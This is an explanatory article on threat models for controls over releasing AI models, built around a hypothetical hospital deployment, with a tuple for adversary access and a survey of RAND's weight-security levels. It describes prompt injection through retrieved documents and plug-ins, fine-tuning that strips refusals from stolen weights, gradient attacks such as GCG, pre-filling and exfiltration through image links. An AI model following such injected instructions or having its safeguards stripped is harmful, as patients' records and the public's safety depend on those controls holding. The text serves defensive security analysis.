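# Threat models for AI release controls when adversaries can read the weights and control part of the surrounding software

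## Models, the software around them and the controls on their release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Most of what it can do comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A big model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and anyone who has that file and the architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, can run the model on any machine with enough memory.

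A release control is any measure that determines who gets a model's weights, capabilities or outputs, and on what conditions. Companies want such controls because a model that helps a biologist design a treatment may also help somebody design a dangerous virus, and because other software now acts on what models write by deleting files, sending messages and placing orders. How well a control works depends on who is trying to get past it. A thief who has the weights, or the author of a plug-in that handles the model's output, has many more options than a customer who types prompts into a web page.

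### The path of one request

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's gene-therapy research group uses software built around a capable model that an AI company hosts on its own servers. The software can look up trial records in the patient database, search the literature and order laboratory materials. A researcher asks it which patients in the current trial reacted badly to the viral vector (the emptied-out virus that carries the new gene into their cells) and whether there is enough reagent to repeat their blood tests.

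1. The hospital's application builds a prompt. It joins the question to a block of standing instructions, a description of each available tool and whatever documents it has retrieved. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, warn that current models do not rigorously separate these parts. If a retrieved lab report contains a hidden instruction, the model may follow it as though the researcher had typed it. Security engineers call this prompt injection.
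2. The runtime, meaning the program and hardware that load the weights, computes an output from the prompt. In this case the output is a structured request: the name of the database tool, and the arguments for a query.
3. The application parses that output and extracts the arguments. Mistakes here can be very dull and still matter. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), nccdavid, who writes for the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of an application that handles comma-separated tables: an attacker who gets the model to insert one extra comma may corrupt whatever program reads the table next.
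4. The application runs the query, using the hospital's own database password, and puts the result into a new prompt. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a final answer.
5. The application displays the answer. Even this step carries risk, because an image link in the answer can have patient data packed into its address, and the researcher's browser will send that data out when it fetches the image.

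The model only produces responses to the context it is given. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." *SafeHarness* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools), expresses this process formally. At step $k$, the surrounding software gives the model $M$ a context $c_k$ and receives a response $r_k = M(c_k)$. If $r_k$ contains a call to tool $t_i$ with arguments $a_k$, the software executes the call and includes the result in the next context, $c_{k+1}$. Ordinary code does everything else, including choosing what goes into $c_k$ and deciding whether to execute the call.

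That ordinary code is the consuming software, meaning everything that builds the model's inputs or acts on its outputs, such as applications, agent frameworks, plug-ins, parsers and tools. Its parts may belong to different parties. The database tool runs at the hospital, but a web search tool may well run on the AI company's servers, as several of Anthropic's tools do.

*AGATE* (2026) proposes a defence that monitors agents while they run. It divides a deployment into the model's context, the middleware that assembles inputs and dispatches tool calls, and the host's assets, such as files, credentials and processes. It measures security by changes to the assets. This suits the patient database, because a malicious query does no harm until a program executes it. It works poorly for the virus problem, because the text itself may be harmful even if no tool runs.

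### The three things a release control can govern

The company's biggest decision about the hospital is whether to hand over the model's weights or keep them and answer requests over the network. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release* that a host can monitor use, limit its rate and block a user at any time, whereas a model on someone else's machine is hard or impossible to monitor. A developer also cannot take back published weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that a developer should therefore test a model before publication on the assumption that adversaries will tamper with it. A host, by contrast, can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it later restored. Zingg and colleagues attribute the interruption to US export controls, which could not have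 disabled copies of the weights on private disks.

A control can also govern a capability while the weights stay where they are. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, which anyone could use, separate AI systems called classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme to give selected life scientists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. The gene-therapy group in the invented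 hospital is the sort of customer this programme is for, because its ordinary questions about viral vectors would otherwise keep going to the weaker model.

The narrowest control decides whether to release a single output. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built one for tutoring software that should not give students the answer. The model proposes a reply, which can take effect only if a single release function permits it. If the proposal fails a check, the student sees a stock reply instead. Kadir ran 599 proposals through the function. Without it, a majority of a three-model panel judged that 181 of them gave away too much; with the strictest setting, none did. But that setting replaced 581 of the 599 replies, and the panel rated what remained as less helpful. Kadir also revised the rules of an early version of the checker until they scored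 perfectly on 200 test cases, but they then caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases that used encoded answers. A release function can ensure that every released output has passed the check, but the check may still miss bad outputs. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a function that every database query and every order for materials has to pass.

Controls on capabilities and outputs, as in these two examples, are software that surrounds a hosted model. Releasing the weights therefore undoes these controls for anyone who receives the file, unless the developer has removed the capability from the weights or locked it inside them.

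### Reading, writing and running the weights

A threat model is a written statement of what a system protects, what the adversary wants, what access and resources they have, and what the designer assumes they cannot do. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that stating what a system does not protect against matters as much as stating what it does. Kadir gives a short example. The assets include the target answer and the record of who may see it. The adversary controls the student's messages and may use role play, encodings or many small requests spread over a conversation. The design assumes that user text cannot alter the trusted parts of the system and that all output reaches the release function. It offers no protection if a trusted part is compromised or if output escapes through an unlogged channel.

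The hospital's threat model must cover at least two things that need protection, the patient records and the model's ability to help with virus design, and an adversary may want only one of them. It must also specify what "access" to the weights means, because the word can mean three different things.

Read access is the ability to copy the weights, and write access is the ability to change the weights that somebody else will run. Zingg and colleagues describe how an attacker can get write access without breaking into anything, by altering a published model and posting it on a site that looks like the original one. A user can catch the swap by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the developer's, but not every user knows to do this. People who can only run the model, such as the hospital's researchers, get its outputs but never see its weights.

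An adversary who can read a model's weights can't necessarily run the model, either. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia processors even in compressed form. That hardware would cost about $200,000, not counting servers. The obstacle is mostly one of budget, since an adversary can rent such machines and small models fit on a personal computer.

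Formal work makes similar distinctions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) collects an adversary's abilities in a set, ATK, which records whether they can see the model and whether they can choose the context it works from, either in use or during learning. Everyday threat models are often less precise. *SafeHarness* assumes an adversary who may compromise any external channel but cannot directly modify the weights or the code around the model. That assumption covers both an adversary with a perfect copy of the weights and one who has never seen them, although the two are not equally dangerous.

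### The adversary's copy and the deployed instance

Suppose an adversary has copied the weights of the hospital's model. The adversary's copy runs on the adversary's machines. The company still runs the deployed instance for the hospital, and the adversary has no more access to it than before.

Adversaries who hold a copy of the weights have complete control over that copy. They choose the prompt, including the standing instructions, and they write the runtime, so no classifier or filter checks the requests or output unless they install one. The only remaining safeguards are those inside the weights, such as a trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, and these can be easy to remove. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, further training on relatively few examples can remove safeguards while the model keeps its full capabilities, and a thief could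 then pass the altered version on to others. Changing a copy in this way, by further training or by direct edits, is called tampering. It differs from write access because nobody else runs the altered file unless the adversary persuades them to.

The theft gives the thief no control over the deployed instance. Editing the stolen copy does not change the deployed one. The stolen copy has no connection to the hospital's database and no password for it, and it cannot place an order in the hospital's name. To obtain the patient records, the thief still has to get something past the hospital's software.

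An attacker who has the weights can look inside the model while it computes and use what they see to search for inputs that make it misbehave. Zingg and colleagues report from earlier research that such attacks can outperform the best ones that use only the model's outputs. Some also work against other models, occasionally unrelated ones, and they should be even more likely to work against a deployed instance with identical weights. The attacker could therefore spend a month using their own copy to refine a paragraph that makes the model request every record in the trial, then put it in a document that the hospital's software will retrieve. The deployed model may well make the request, but whether any records leave the hospital depends on the code that receives the request.

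### Kerckhoffs's principle

Designing for an enemy who already has the machinery is an old idea. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The modern form of the principle is that a cryptosystem's security must lie only in its keys, and everything else should count as public knowledge (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). Security engineers have since applied the rule well beyond ciphers. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Friday Star Wars*, 2005).

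Weights can be kept secret, but they don't meet Kerckhoffs's third requirement for a key, which is that people can remember it without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think readers too often forget the part about changing it. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that secrets should be few and easy to replace. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at their original precision, every cluster of machines that serves a model needs a copy, and a company whose weights are stolen can train a successor but cannot make the stolen file stop working. Weights look much more like the codebooks that Kerckhoffs wanted armies to give up. His complaint about secrecy was about the material part of a system, its tables, dictionaries and devices, which too many people hold and which could be exposed in any skirmish.

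None of this obliges a company to publish its weights. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder, but relying on that secrecy is a mistake. For each thing it wants to protect, the company needs to be able to name a secret or a protected component that remains once an attacker knows the weights.

This is fairly easy for the patient records. The database password remains, and so does the code that checks each query against the researcher's permissions. That code belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must behave correctly for a control to hold. The password must stay out of the prompt because, as nccdavid points out, a well-chosen question can extract anything in it.

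Controlling the virus-design capability is much harder. If a thief has a working copy of the model, the company's classifiers and customer lists still restrain everyone else, but not the thief. The thief is then limited only by hardware, skill and money, unless using the file also requires a secret the thief doesn't have. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a file format for distributing models, tries to add such a secret by encrypting the weights. Its threat model assumes that the adversary has the entire file but not the decryption keys, which closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It also assumes that the service distributing the keys is trustworthy, and treats protecting that service as out of scope.

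The same theft thus affects the records and the capability differently, and this difference would change if the adversary had altered the weights the hospital runs or written its database plug-in. What still constrains the adversary under each kind of access?

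## How to describe the adversary's access and resources

A designer has to write down what an adversary can access and what resources they have before working out what still constrains them. Many security papers use a phrase such as "white-box attacker" for this, which can leave much unspecified. A safer method is to go through each part of the system in a fixed order and record what the adversary can access there, even when the answer is "nothing".

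### Weights, runtime, prompt and software

A description of the adversary's access starts with whether they can read the weights, write them, do both or do neither. An adversary can have write access without read access. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, meaning train it further on their own examples, which changes weights the customers never see. A customer who is the only one running the result has merely altered a copy, but has write access once colleagues start using it.

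The entry should next specify whether the adversary can observe the runtime, alter it, or do neither. Observing can mean anything from timing the replies to copying the machine's whole memory, so the entry should specify which. Even ordinary queries can reveal details of a model's internals. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025), describes researchers who queried commercial models and worked out their internal width and one layer of their weights (up to some mathematical symmetries).

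The entry for the prompt lists which of these parts the adversary can write: the system instructions that the application puts first, the user's text, the retrieved documents, and the tool results. Outsiders often control more of the prompt than it seems. In nccdavid's example, a model summarises forum threads, so anyone who can post a comment can write part of the prompt in somebody else's session. The hospital's literature search gives every author of a biology preprint the same access.

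The entry for the consuming software should name specific components. An engineer who knows that the adversary wrote the database plug-in knows which messages to distrust, whereas "the supply chain may be compromised" is too vague to design against. Kadir lists every trusted part of the tutoring system instead of the compromised ones: the code that selects the mode, the authorisation lookup, the release function, the checkers, the stock replies and the log writer. The model that drafts the replies is not on the list, so the design has to work even when the drafts are bad.

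### Budget and missing secrets

An adversary's resources include money, time, skill, data, computing power and the number of attempts they can make. The number of attempts matters a lot with language models. For example, GCG is an attack that uses a model's weights to find a string of text that gets past its refusals. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments). A thief can run these queries unnoticed on a stolen copy, while a customer who sent that many near-identical messages to a hosted model would probably lose the account.

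Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that if a cluster of processors can break a defence in 24 hours, it is not hard to break in the sense that good encryption is. That much computing power seems right for a state but excessive for a casual attacker such as a student, so the threat model should specify a computing budget for each.

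Finally, the designer lists the secrets that the adversary lacks, such as the database password or a key that decrypts the weights. If the adversary lacks none, the control's security depends entirely on the resources an attack requires and the limits on the adversary's access.

The answers fit into a tuple:

$$A = (W, R, P, S, B)$$

Here $W$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the adversary's access to the weights, the runtime, the prompt and the consuming software, and $B$ is the adversary's budget and the secrets they lack. Each tuple describes access to one running instance of the model, so describing an adversary who has stolen the weights takes two tuples, one for their own copy and one for the deployed instance.

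### When a control holds

A control holds against $A$ if $A$'s chance of success within budget $B$ stays below a stated number $\varepsilon$. The designer first has to fix what counts as success, and over what period. If $\Sigma(A)$ is the set of all strategies that $A$'s access and budget allow, the control $C$ holds when

$$\sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma(A)} \Pr[\sigma \text{ succeeds against } C] < \varepsilon .$$

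In words, even the best available strategy succeeds less often than $\varepsilon$. This standard is demanding because it includes strategies that nobody has tried yet. Nasr and colleagues show why a weaker standard is not enough. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

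The probability also has to cover every attempt the adversary's budget allows, not just one. Suppose a filter misses one malicious request in 1,000 and its misses are independent. An adversary who can send 5,000 requests gets at least one through with probability $1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$.

Occasionally someone can prove that a control holds. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, study software that publishes a model's answers after a checker has approved them. An attacker might get one answer approved and then publish a different one under the same approval. To prevent this, the software issues a receipt containing a hash of the approved text and the identifiers of its request and contract, and checks that all three match before publishing.

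In their formal game, the adversary sees a valid receipt and wins if any other combination of text, request and contract is accepted with that receipt. Any change to the request or the contract fails the comparison, so the adversary can win only by finding two different texts with the same hash. With SHA-256, the hash function they use, an adversary who tries $q$ texts by brute force has a chance of about $q^2/2^{257}$, so even $2^{80}$ attempts give a chance of only about $2^{-97}$. The proof assumes that only the trusted software can issue receipts and that nobody can alter the text between the check and publication.

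It also covers only the harm that the game describes. Alpay and Alpay tested the checker itself on 302 answers in which human annotators had found unsupported claims, and the version with the largest model accepted 291 of those answers. The receipts guarantee that readers get the approved answer, but that answer may well be wrong.

### Why extra access never makes a control safer

Suppose adversary $A'$ has everything $A$ has and something more, such as extra access, a bigger budget or another secret. $A'$ can ignore the extra and act as $A$ would, so $\Sigma(A) \subseteq \Sigma(A')$. The best strategy in the larger set is at least as good for the adversary as the best in the smaller one. A control that holds against $A'$ therefore also holds against $A$, and giving the adversary more access never makes an unchanged control safer.

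An attacker who has the weights can still use attacks that don't require them, such as searching directly over text. When testers sometimes find that attackers do worse with the weights than without them, it is because they chose a poor attack. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks, which require the weights, were still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that search directly over text.

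Some kinds of access also bring others with them:

- Reading the weights and owning enough hardware gives full control of the runtime, the prompt and the surrounding software, but only on the adversary's copy.
- Observing all of the runtime's memory gives read access to the weights, which have to be there for the model to run. Hardware that keeps its memory encrypted is meant to break this link.
- Altering the runtime gives control of the whole prompt and output of that instance, because the altered program can replace either.
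- Controlling a tool gives control of its results, which go into the next prompt.

A cautious designer also assumes that an adversary who controls any part of the prompt chooses the model's output, although this doesn't strictly follow. nccdavid recommended this in 2024, advising engineers to treat the model as a possible threat actor and deny it access to anything they would not give an attacker.

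### Two published schemes

NIST lists four capabilities for attackers of generative AI. Query access (sending the model requests) and resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will take in) both belong under $P$. Model control is the ability to modify the weights. The fourth capability, control of some of the training data, has no entry in the tuple. An attacker who plants malicious training examples changes the weights without editing the file directly, so it makes sense to record this capability as limited write access.

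NIST's category of model control is rather broad. NIST gives fine-tuning services and openly available weights as examples, but a fine-tuning customer changes a model on the company's machines, while someone who downloads the weights changes only their own copy. NIST treats reading the weights as part of the attacker's knowledge and leaves it off the list.

The larger gaps are in $R$, $S$ and $B$. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks specific to machine learning, but it means the classification only partly describes an attacker who writes a malicious plug-in. Resource control covers changing what the model reads, but no capability on the list covers changing what happens to the model's output. For older, predictive systems NIST does include control of the source code, but this means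 the code of the learning algorithm and its libraries. The classification also has no dimension for money or time, although NIST warns that tests may miss what people with more time, resources or luck would find. It does list attackers' goals, which the tuple lacks. In NIST's terms, stealing the patient records is a privacy compromise and getting help with virus design is misuse enablement.

The other scheme, from Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the person instead. It is for developers about to publish a model's weights. It grades an actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. The tier boundaries are $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million for money, and a day, a week, a month and six months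 for time.

Zhang based the money tiers on what real attacks have cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The time tiers have a weaker basis, because they combine how long terrorists spent planning with how many days hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

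Even rough tiers would improve on current practice. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 developers of advanced models and found unexplained phrases such as "well-resourced", while several policies did not describe an actor at all. The company Magic gave one of the more specific descriptions, a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Such details affect the tests. Without a budget, for example, evaluators can't tell whether to give the model five attempts at a dangerous task or 100.

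One of Zhang's two worked profiles, which could fit the hospital example, is a radicalised graduate microbiologist working alone, with access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and between one and six months. Zhang puts this person in the second technical tier, for people who can run a model themselves, but also gives them minimal experience beyond consumer chat interfaces, which sounds closer to the first tier. The tier matters because someone in the first could not use a copy of the weights without help.

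Zhang's scheme specifies most of $B$, drawing partly on the RAND Corporation's five levels of operational capacity for groups that might steal weights. It has no attribute for access to the runtime, the prompt or the consuming software. Such an attribute is hardly necessary when the weights are published, since everyone controls their own copy. But when the model is hosted, two people with identical profiles can have completely different access.

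### Four adversaries at the hospital

The table describes four adversaries in the hospital example. The state has two rows because it has both a copy of the model and a way to reach the deployed instance. The budgets are invented and use Zhang's bands for money and time.

| Adversary | Weights ($W$) | Runtime ($R$) | Prompt ($P$) | Consuming software ($S$) | Budget and missing secrets ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
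| Outside user of the company's public chat service | None | None | User text in their own chats; public documents that the hospital's search may retrieve | None | Under $1,000 and a month; lacks a hospital login and the database password |
| Authorised customer: a member of the research group who administers its application | None | Observes word probabilities, if the service returns them | All parts, in the group's own sessions | The hospital's application, but not the company's filters | Under $1,000, up to six months, expert biology and a laboratory; lacks the company's administrator credentials |
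| State with stolen weights, on its own copy | Read | Alter | All parts | All of it | Over $10 million and six months; lacks nothing, unless the file needs a key |
| The same state, against the hospital | Read | None | Public documents that the hospital's search may retrieve | None | As above; lacks a hospital login and the database password |
| Author of a compromised database plug-in | None | None | The plug-in's results and its description in the prompt | The database plug-in | Under $50,000 and six months; may already have the database password |

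The outside user has to get past the company's filters to obtain help with a virus, and past the hospital's software to obtain the records. The authorised customer is harder to stop. If the company has lifted its biology safeguards for this group, no filter blocks that person from using the dangerous capability, and the company depends on having vetted the group properly and on noticing misuse afterwards. The customer may also be authorised to see the trial's records, in which case a permission check will not prevent them from misusing what they see.

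The state can do almost anything with its own copy of the model. It has little more access to the hospital's system than the outside user does, though it can test attacks on its own copy first.

The plug-in's author has never seen the weights but may be the most dangerous of the four to the patients. If the plug-in holds the database password, its author can take the records without using the model. Neither filtering the model's output nor keeping the weights completely secret would prevent this.

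The state and the plug-in's author each have something the other lacks, so a control that stops one might not stop the other. A company that tested only against the adversary with the most money would miss the plug-in. The two might also work together. The state could use its copy of the weights to find a tool result that reliably misleads the model, and the plug-in could then deliver it. If this is plausible, it needs a separate row that combines the access of both.

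The table is written from the company's point of view. The hospital might add a row for the company, since Zingg and colleagues count a developer who serves a different model from the one the user expects as an adversary. That developer can write the weights and alter the runtime.

### Undefined terms and convenient exclusions

Papers define "white-box" differently. Nasr and colleagues define it as complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, internal states and gradients. They class an attacker who sees only the output scores, or logits, as black-box. *MechAudit-40* (2026) counts access to weights, gradients or logits as white-box. If a hosted service returns logits to its customers, a customer who sees only those could be a black-box attacker under the first definition and a white-box attacker under the second.

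Some definitions of the adversary's access go beyond reading the weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sometimes includes access to the training or fine-tuning pipeline. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes backdoors in the weights, which are hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off. Planting one requires write access. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) adds full access to the robot's programming interface and system parameters, which are part of the software that uses the model.

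NIST's definitions aren't consistent either. Its general classification requires a white-box attacker to know the training data, and calls an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data "gray-box". In its discussion of evasion attacks, a white-box attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters. The state that stole the hospital model's weights is therefore gray-box under the first definition and white-box under the second. Someone who reads that a control "fails in the white-box setting" can't tell whether it fails against customers, thieves or saboteurs.

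The other common fault is to exclude the most likely attack. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks that get models to break their safety rules, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give white-box attackers full access to the parameters, gradients and architecture, yet assume that they cannot fine-tune the model or use pre-filling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it to continue. They say this lets them study failures that come from the model's own behaviour. That is a fair way to compare prompts, but anyone with the parameters could use both methods, and pre-filling takes very little effort. Results under this assumption can't justify publishing a model's weights, because they don't cover attackers who fine-tune or pre-fill.

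Writing out the tuple makes contradictions in a threat model easier to see. An adversary with $W = \text{read}$ and enough hardware controls everything about their own copy of the model, including pre-filling. It is therefore contradictory to assume that an adversary has the weights but can't pre-fill, unless they lack the resources to run the model.

Other exclusions are sensible. Kadir leaves out break-ins to the production system's access controls, which a tutoring company can defend by ordinary means. The designer should be able to justify each exclusion by naming the access, secret or money the adversary lacks, or another safeguard that deals with the attack. At the hospital, the assumption that "the adversary cannot alter tool results" is no longer safe once an outsider writes one of the plug-ins.

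## When to assume the adversary can read the weights

The table of hospital adversaries includes a state that has already stolen the weights. A real company rarely knows whether this has happened, so it has to decide which adversaries to treat as if they had the weights. That decision depends mostly on where the copies are, how capable the adversary is and how long the weights have to stay secret.

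### How weights get out

The simplest way for an adversary to get read access is for the developer to publish the weights online. Everyone can then read them, so securing particular copies no longer has any value, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out. This study by RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the scale that companies and journalists now use to discuss weight theft.

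A developer can also ship the weights to a customer, such as a hospital that doesn't want patient data to leave the building. The hospital's administrators would then control the machines that hold the weights in memory, so the designer should assume they can read the weights unless the hardware keeps its memory encrypted. The weights would also be only as safe as the hospital's network. Suppose, for illustration, that ten customers each hold a copy and each copy has an independent 5% chance per year of leaking. The chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

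Outsiders can steal weights over the network or by getting into a building. In April 2025 TIME's *Exclusive Report* described a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. While talking to officials and data-centre operators, they had heard of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The account is second-hand, and the stolen property may not have been weights.

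Insiders already have some of the access that a thief needs. They may act on their own, or an outsider may bribe them, blackmail them or get them hired to steal the weights. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

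### Why a leak is permanent

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked on several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company's report of the same name, says that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Anthropic could do this because the contractors could only run the models on machines they didn't control. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

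Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal it.

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Anyone with a leaked copy can wait for cheaper hardware or better tampering methods.

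A developer may not know that its weights have been stolen. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders such as state hackers) go undiscovered for years. The absence of a known theft is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are still secret, especially if the likely thief is an intelligence agency with no reason to publish them.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

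RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a technique if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in secret.

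The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the file
- attacks specific to AI, including copying a model through its outputs
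- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means, such as wiretaps or the radio signals that equipment gives off
- physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Many of these are separate ways to get the same file. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup, and RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for gaps in another.

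RAND then defined five operational capacities, which describe an attacker's people, time and money, and five security levels, each meant to stop an attacker of the corresponding capacity. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the capacities unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
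|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
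| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes what a state has already spent on tools, infrastructure and agents. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year. A company can therefore face a $10 million operation even if it isn't a country's top espionage target.

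The higher security levels in the table come with weaker assurances. RAND defines level 1 as a system that "can likely thwart" amateurs, but level 5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. It also said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. This is partly because a hosted model must be connected to the internet to serve customers, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any connected system against a determined and capable state.

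The experts estimated how feasible each technique was for each type of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND (2024) gave one of these estimates as percentages in a press release. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Eight of the 38 techniques were probably infeasible for the first three types of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two state-level types. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

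These numbers are rough averages of expert opinion about attacks on an average technology company with level 1 security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain, so the numbers are not the chances of losing the weights. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. At the extremes, some thought level 3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

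### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. According to Protothema, a Greek news site, the newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

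Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in The Free Press Journal, 2026). She said that level 3 is well below what a company needs to defend against a state like China.

Anthropic had already admitted much of this in August, in an appendix on weight security in its Risk Report. According to the blog post on that report, Anthropic designed its protections for these models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop such attackers.

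ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 differ despite their similar names. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, and RAND's example is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic would count such a person as a sophisticated insider, its own description puts its security slightly below RAND's level 3, consistent with the newspaper's report.

The appendix lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights. Staff use hardware security keys and authorised devices, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Only approved programs can run. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, restricts cloud storage to certain locations and rejects privileged operations that come from unapproved parts of the network. Central monitoring looks for anomalies, and bandwidth limits slow large outbound transfers. The public version redacts caveats to six of the ten controls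 without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well any particular control, such as the bandwidth limits, works.

Anthropic expects protecting the weights from theft to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers with uneven security and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Its other safeguards also make theft more attractive by making it harder to get unrestricted use of the model in other ways. These safeguards include stricter checks on customers, limits on accounts whose data the company doesn't retain, and defences against copying a model through its outputs.

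In response to the Financial Times report, Anthropic said protecting the most powerful models was a national security problem that government and industry must tackle together. A spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for computers used in development, according to *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew article from the Israeli outlet ynet. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet, the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

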